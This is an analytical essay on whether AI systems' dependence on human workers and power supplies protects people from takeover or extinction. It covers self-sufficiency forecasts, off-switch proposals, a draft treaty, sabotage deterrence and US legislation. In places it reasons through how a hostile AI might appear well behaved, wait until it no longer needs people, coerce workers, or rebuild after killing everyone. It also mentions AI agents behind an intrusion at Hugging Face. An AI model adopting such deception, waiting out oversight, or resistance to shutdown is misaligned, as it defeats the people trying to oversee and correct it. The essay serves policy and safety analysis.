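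An AI might also not care whether it survived. According to the essay, an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everybody, but murder-suicide does happen among humans, and an AI might do something similar.

If an AI still needs human workers and wants to keep existing, that is a strong argument against it suddenly killing everyone. It is a much weaker argument against a takeover that leaves people running the power stations, which they already do for wages. The AI could also wait to kill people until it no longer needs them.

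The reply about testing is the weakest part because it depends on an AI having to practise in secret. Companies want to automate factories and power stations to save money, so an AI could learn to run a chip factory on its owner's instructions. People would notice, but they would probably consider it a success.

A commenter on the essay complains that it never considers the problem from the AI's side and so leaves out obvious partial solutions. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long.

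Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that share the same technology sometimes fail together, and people restore them afterwards. Some AI activity benefits people and some harms them, and the harm grows as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If AI systems can't restore themselves, fewer of them recover from each failure as the human population shrinks. The number of AI systems then falls, which reduces the harm, so they never drive the human population to zero. This protection can disappear once AI systems can restore themselves.

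The result depends on the model's assumptions, especially that AI systems do not plan. They behave in whatever way has helped their kind to multiply, so the model can't represent a system that needs people today but is preparing to do without them. The human population could also stay above zero but be very small. Still, the model shows that AI systems' dependence on people can protect people even if the systems are indifferent to them.

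### Cotra and Lee on when AI could manage alone

The argument from dependence holds only while AI systems depend on people. In a post from early 2026, Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as the milestone to watch. AI systems would reach it if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, then mine raw materials, make chips and build more data centres, and later find substitutes for whatever ran out.

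Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems actually do as well as what they could do. An AI able to run every power station would still not be self-sufficient if people ran them and no robots were available to take over. Cotra doesn't think this gap would last long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because that would be faster and cheaper.

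In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

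Lee's first reason is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force a task needs. Robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks poor control software is the more important limit. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that their "brains", rather than their bodies, keep them from being very useful. Lee partly agrees, because he thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them.

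Lee puts more weight on repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Lee once visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown, but its robots were still not everywhere, perhaps because they needed too much engineering and maintenance for a business with thin profits. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable humanoid robots.

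Cotra asked Lee whether a steady doubling in production would change his mind. If factories make 10,000 usable robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little more than 13. This fits Cotra's forecast if a few million robots are enough. But if each robot works for only a week, the 5 million or so made in the tenth year would keep only about 100,000 working at any one time. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production has taken off. He doubts that anyone can predict when robots will become durable, just as ten years ago nobody could predict how long self-driving cars would take to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%.

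They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but have never written down. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

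Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do these workers' jobs because it is profitable, so the knowledge will pass to AI before anybody disappears. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questions how profitable the automation would be, since a chip factory would not necessarily run much faster without its staff. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and that automation would help to build more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but wonders whether the tacit knowledge itself is the real obstacle to building them. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

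If that knowledge is the obstacle, the companies with the strongest reason to record it are already trying to do so and finding it difficult. But they have been trying to transfer it from one group of people to another, and nobody yet knows whether learning it would be as hard for an AI system that had watched every machine in a factory for years.

Self-sufficient AI would also need more than chip factories. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) criticised an earlier forecast that robot factories would build more robot factories, asking who would mine and transport the materials. Producing much more of one advanced product means producing more of everything that goes into it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the many small jobs that nobody would bother to automate one at a time.

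She also sees a path that needs few humanoid robots. A superintelligence might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. There is little evidence either way, except that bacteria already copy themselves.

### A few thousand people with earpieces

Full self-sufficiency matters most for the risk of human extinction. Cotra thinks a weaker milestone may matter more for policy, and proposes asking how few people an AI population could manage with. Those people might need no expertise. They could wear cameras and earpieces while the AI told them what to pick up and where to put it, and millions of machines could do the rest.

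Lee agrees that this would come earlier, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything that people can. But he doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, and at one point suggests tens of millions. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the remaining 1%, and there are many such places. He adds that if the AI needed only a thousand workers, it could use bad robots instead and keep replacing them.

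Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it, though neither has counted. Cotra wants someone to go through the whole chain of work, record what people and machines each do, and track how the number of people changes. The number matters because an AI that needed ten million workers would depend on much of society, whereas one that needed a thousand might find enough people who were willing to help or could be forced to.

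Both forecasts are therefore judgements rather than calculations. Lee's is based on past delays in developing robots, and Cotra's on recent rapid progress in AI software and the investment behind it. Lee and Cotra largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became cheap, numerous and easy to repair. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or automation stopped spreading through the industries that AI depends on.

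### Starting again from solar panels

An AI that killed everybody too early might only need to keep a small part of itself running while it rebuilt, rather than the present economy. People who expect a sudden takeover sometimes defend this possibility with a thought experiment.

Suppose everybody dies at once. One AI system survives, as clever as John von Neumann but no cleverer, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots search nearby houses for more chips and panels, and each chip they find runs another copy of the system. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. The system has plenty of time, because solar panels last about 30 years and well-kept chips may last for decades.

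Sceptics reply that the grid would collapse within days, that the generators would fail within weeks or months, and that robots and chips also depend on an industrial economy that would no longer exist. The first two points are probably right, as the estimates for unattended power stations suggest, but a machine with its own solar panels wouldn't need the grid or the generators. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrical engineer could get round that with batteries and ordinary parts, so a system with von Neumann's abilities and usable hands could too. At least one sceptic has conceded that such a system could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

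Some parts of this story have better evidence than others. Solar panels last for decades. Chips may last that long with gentle use, but the AI chips Google has kept running at full load are only about eight years old. Robots can already do simple household jobs under remote control, but nobody has shown that a group of robots can keep itself repaired for years with scavenged parts. If the two original robots both broke in the first month, the plan would fail, so a real system would be safer with many more robots in many places.

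The system would eventually need new chips. Defenders of the thought experiment argue that it could draw the circuit patterns with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with ASML's machines. Electron beams can draw finer detail, and the equipment is far easier to build. Human companies mostly don't make chips this way because it is very slow, but an AI with no competitors could make up for the slow speed by filling huge warehouses with these machines.

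The time an electron beam takes to draw a pattern is the charge required per unit of area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam's current. If the coating on a silicon wafer needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers 200 square centimetres, and the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. An extreme-ultraviolet machine can print about 150 wafers an hour, so matching it would take more than 80,000 electron-beam machines. A system that could wait might not need to match it, but chipmaking also requires very pure chemicals and hundreds of other precise steps. Engineers do use electron beams to make research chips and the stencils for ordinary chip production. Nobody has built a simplified chip industry around them, so the idea that robots could build one from scrap is conjecture, as is a sceptical guess that recovery would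 take at least 300 to 3,000 years.

The size of the AI matters more than any of this. A 400-watt solar panel produces about 70 watts on average, counting nights and cloudy days. A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so it would need more than 90 panels and a large set of batteries to run continuously. One of Nvidia's current racks would need nearly 1,900 panels. Defenders of the thought experiment expect a future superintelligence to run on a single chip. If they are right, at least some of its routes would not depend on the power grid. If it needed a whole gigawatt data centre, it would have to find and connect about 14 million panels before its generators ran out of fuel.

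## Whether that dependence gives people the power to stop it

An AI system that runs on a gigawatt of electricity needs somebody to supply it, but this gives people power over the system only if they can cut the supply and are willing to. For example, British coal miners threatened to strike in February 1981 over plans to close mines, and the government gave way because the country had too little coal in stock. The government then built up stocks at the power stations. When the miners went on strike in March 1984, the power stations kept running, and a year later the miners returned to work without an agreement. Britain depended on coal in both years, but by 1984 the government could hold out longer than the miners.

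Anyone who claims that people could stop an AI by withholding something it needs should be able to answer four questions:

1. Who controls the supply?
2. Do they know that they have a reason to cut it?
3. Would cutting it hurt people more than it hurts the AI?
4. Can the AI wait until it no longer needs the supply?

### Control, warning, cost and time

The people who run power stations work for thousands of companies and governments with different interests. If an AI runs in one building, a single utility can cut off its grid supply, though not its generators. If it runs in many countries, any one of their governments can keep it running. Far fewer companies control the supply of new chips, but an AI could run for years on the chips it already has.

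The owners also need a reason to act. A utility won't disconnect a paying customer that seems to be behaving well, and a capable AI that depends on the grid has a strong incentive to seem well behaved. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to realise that its own agents were responsible, and until then nobody could have told a utility which building to disconnect.

People have the most leverage where they can cut the AI's power without cutting everybody else's. Cutting power to one data centre mostly costs its owner money, but cutting it to a whole region also stops water pumps and hospital equipment, perhaps while the data centre runs on its generators.

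An AI that expects to need people for only a few more years may do best to wait, as the British government did. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of discovering that the AI is hostile or replacing it with a newer model. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but its chance of lasting 50 years is under 8%. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to manage without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years, so the AI's chance of lasting long enough depends heavily on which of them is right. If the yearly chance of discovery or replacement were 20%, the AI would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. Better monitoring therefore makes waiting a worse plan, although it might also lead the AI to act early.

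### What people can afford to switch off

MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* disputes that people would be willing to cut the supply. Its author expects that once people have connected AI systems to the power grid, the financial system and the internet, they won't be able to bear disconnecting them.

The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team that checks every trade the AI recommends, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm can make many more trades a day and earns much more, so firms that keep close control lose business to firms that don't.

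Another example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then 200 after it adopts AI. If somebody later proposes removing the AI, people will see this as letting 100 more patients die every week, not as a return to an acceptable past. With each better system, removal would mean more deaths, so people become less likely to switch the AI off.

The essay compares a deliberate shutdown with two accidental ones. The 2003 blackout contributed to as many as 90 deaths, and the essay puts deaths from the 2021 Texas power failure at about 700. Other counts for Texas are lower, and O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, gives more than 200 for the storm. On either count, anyone who proposed causing such a blackout would face fierce opposition.

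However, the harm from a shutdown does not alone explain why people would refuse it. Suppose a blackout would kill 100 people and has a 50% chance of stopping an AI that, if it is dangerous, will kill a million. On average, the blackout saves lives if the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 100 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.02%. Officials who took the danger at all seriously would accept that trade. If so much depended on AI that the blackout would kill 100,000 people, the chance would have to be above 20%, and reasonable officials might disagree about whether it was. The essay's argument about the rising harm from a shutdown is therefore stronger for a future economy than for today's, where the main obstacle is disagreement about the danger.

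People have also accepted severe disruption at short notice. On 11 September 2001 US authorities ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and cleared the sky in under three hours. By early April 2020 governments had told or asked about half the world's population to stay at home because of COVID-19. These cases are evidence that large-scale action is politically possible. But in both, people were already dying from an obvious cause, and in 2001 a single agency had clear authority over the aircraft. People might have to act against a superintelligence before it had visibly harmed anyone.

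The essay also mentions that AI makes it cheaper to move from one piece of software to another. This weakens its argument, because a hospital that depends on AI doesn't necessarily depend on one particular AI. If it can change suppliers over a weekend, it can switch off a system that has gone wrong and use another. The essay's argument still holds if most hospitals use the same system, or if the alternatives have the same fault. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, the security executive Darren Guccione says that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few advanced models. To keep a shutdown possible, a government could require hospitals and utilities to have a tested replacement, much as hospitals already keep generators.

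### Extinction and takeover

In May 2025 Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It examines three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate heating of the climate with powerful greenhouse gases. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, which makes killing all of them much harder than causing a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

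The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to survive without human maintainers.

The authors did not rule out extinction, especially through disease or climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war still seem like more real dangers to him than AI. According to The Sociable, the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation.

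The requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers restates the argument from dependence, which is stronger against early extinction than against takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked, and could make some people kill others, as governments have done in many genocides. If that is right, dependence on people would delay extinction but not prevent it.

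People who lose control to an AI might regain it while the AI still needs human workers, though the reply assumes they never would. In May 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland cut electricity production in protest against a new power-sharing government, which fell within two weeks. The British army had no good way to run the power stations without them. Workers who kept an AI's power stations running would have the same kind of leverage.

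But dictators also depend on soldiers, farmers and engineers, and some rule for decades. A person who refuses to work for a dictator usually achieves nothing alone and suffers for it, so most people keep working. An AI that controlled wages, communications and the police could keep people working in the same way. It might not need threats if most people lived well and saw no reason to strike. Workers can resist only if enough of them agree to stop at once, and an AI that read their messages would be well placed to prevent that.

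### Limits through the energy supply

People have more leverage before an AI has control of anything, while it still runs in a few large buildings that need a great deal of electricity. A 2026 proposal would use the energy supply to monitor these buildings and, if necessary, limit them. Before connecting to the grid, the owner of a very large data centre would have to disclose what it would run there, who its customers were and how to shut it down, and independent inspectors would check this information. The owner could get more electricity only by complying, and would have to report major changes after connecting. In an emergency, officials would then know which work they could stop without cutting off a hospital or a bank.

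Some of this already exists for other purposes. Québec's public utility has a tariff for companies that mine cryptocurrency, under which it can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In Texas, a new law lets the grid operator cut power to data centres in an emergency, to prevent blackouts like those of 2021. O'Donovan reports that regulators are still working out the details with the industry.

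These rules are meant to protect the grid, so they serve their purpose even if a data centre switches to its own generators, which would keep an AI running. A limit of 300 hours, or less than two weeks, may also be too short to find out what has gone wrong.

Control over the energy supply would stop being useful if dangerous AI could run in small or hidden places, or in countries that did not take part. Commercial pressure may weaken that control sooner. In some areas, waits of four to six years to connect to the public grid give developers a reason to avoid it, and Reason's *Data centers use lots of electricity* (2026) describes a US bill that would let them. A private power station could make a shutdown easier, because people could cut it off without blacking out a city. But somebody would need the authority to shut it down, and a bill meant to free data centres from grid rules might remove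 that authority.

### A capacity to halt AI development

MIRI's researchers want governments to be able to stop AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this capacity an "Off Switch", by which they mean the laws, institutions and technical tools for a worldwide halt that might last decades. Governments would have to know where the important AI projects were, decide who could order a halt and rehearse an emergency plan. Ideally, there would be several independent ways to shut down each data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* adds that governments should be able to reverse a halt once AI is safe.

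Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they mainly ask governments to keep the option open, which less worried people could also support. The switch is still far from a finished design. Their paper lists about 400 research questions, including whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the delay would be perhaps a couple of years. The treaty would therefore have to cover the whole world.

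It limits how many calculations developers may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so developers could not train another like it, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored building. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to do 10²⁴. A secret project would need many more chips, which should make it easier to find.

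Better training methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at today's upper limit without asking for approval. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods. Without this ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The ban is the most troubling part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues say they are not happy about it.

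The treaty would also come too late for a dangerous model that somebody had already trained, because its rules mainly restrict training. The authors say that controlling the use of such a model would require more intrusive measures.

Barnett and Scher offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial precedent, but it is also a warning. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it in 1972. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on inspections, along with intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and large groups of AI chips are probably easier to find than a biological laboratory. They accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such an agreement.

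### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a treaty would fail without the threat of force. They expect countries to sabotage any rival that tries to build a superintelligence, because it would endanger them whether or not the rival kept control of it. If every government expects sabotage, none will try to build one. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

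The sabotage would begin with spying and secret interference, such as making chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against other targets. Like the off switch, these measures depend on advanced AI needing large, fragile buildings. The authors argue that developers could not easily escape by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction.

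They say this situation already exists but think it has to be maintained. They want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and why, to put data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody bombs one that only runs consumer services such as a shopping assistant. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, since a well-protected project would be hard to deter.

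In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of attack would be believable. Every major power would have to think that superintelligence was near, and that the others thought so too and would really attack. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly expected that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The threshold for superintelligence is also much vaguer than a nuclear test, so a government could easily persuade itself that it was not yet time to act.

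Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project, a 50% chance of daring to attack if it notices, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it attacks. The rival then has only a 32% chance of stopping the project. A government that expected a superintelligence to give it control of the world might accept that risk.

Mowshowitz adds that governments could hide their projects better than they do now, and that sabotage might delay them by only a few months. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Human saboteurs may also find it harder to do damage unnoticed as AI systems take over more of the checking at AI companies. Mowshowitz still thinks governments should have such a plan available.

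Barnett and Scher also point out that, for sabotage to work, security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to get in. Like the treaty, sabotage targets projects that people run, so it offers little protection against an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere.

### What governments had done by December 2026

By the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring an off switch for advanced AI. Of the several bills in Congress, the two most relevant to a shutdown each lacked something the other had. Officials could use the AI Kill Switch Act only after an incident, and could not use it to stop training. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident, which is longer than the three days the whole intrusion at Hugging Face took.

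The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development before any harm occurs, if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A first order could last 45 days. But unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill does not explicitly require companies to build a kill switch. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of the bill's two main sponsors was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without the other.

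In September, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up a separate kill-switch bill. A single senator can refuse such a request, and Rand Paul did, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A week later, lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to enforce the ban (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

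People can support a kill switch without supporting a halt to AI development. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu, who both want companies to be able to stop a dangerous system but reject slowing AI development. Guthrie's reason is that China would not stop, a problem that the draft treaty tries to solve but a domestic kill switch does not address.

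Governments had adopted only modest measures. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models before release and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider a kill switch for some of the AI systems the state buys.

Export rules have done more to show governments where AI chips are, although their purpose is to limit sales to China. In November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad, and Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are. Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. The draft treaty would require inspectors to account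 for every group of more than 16 advanced chips, but US officials were still trying to find out where one of Nvidia's major customers had sent its chips.
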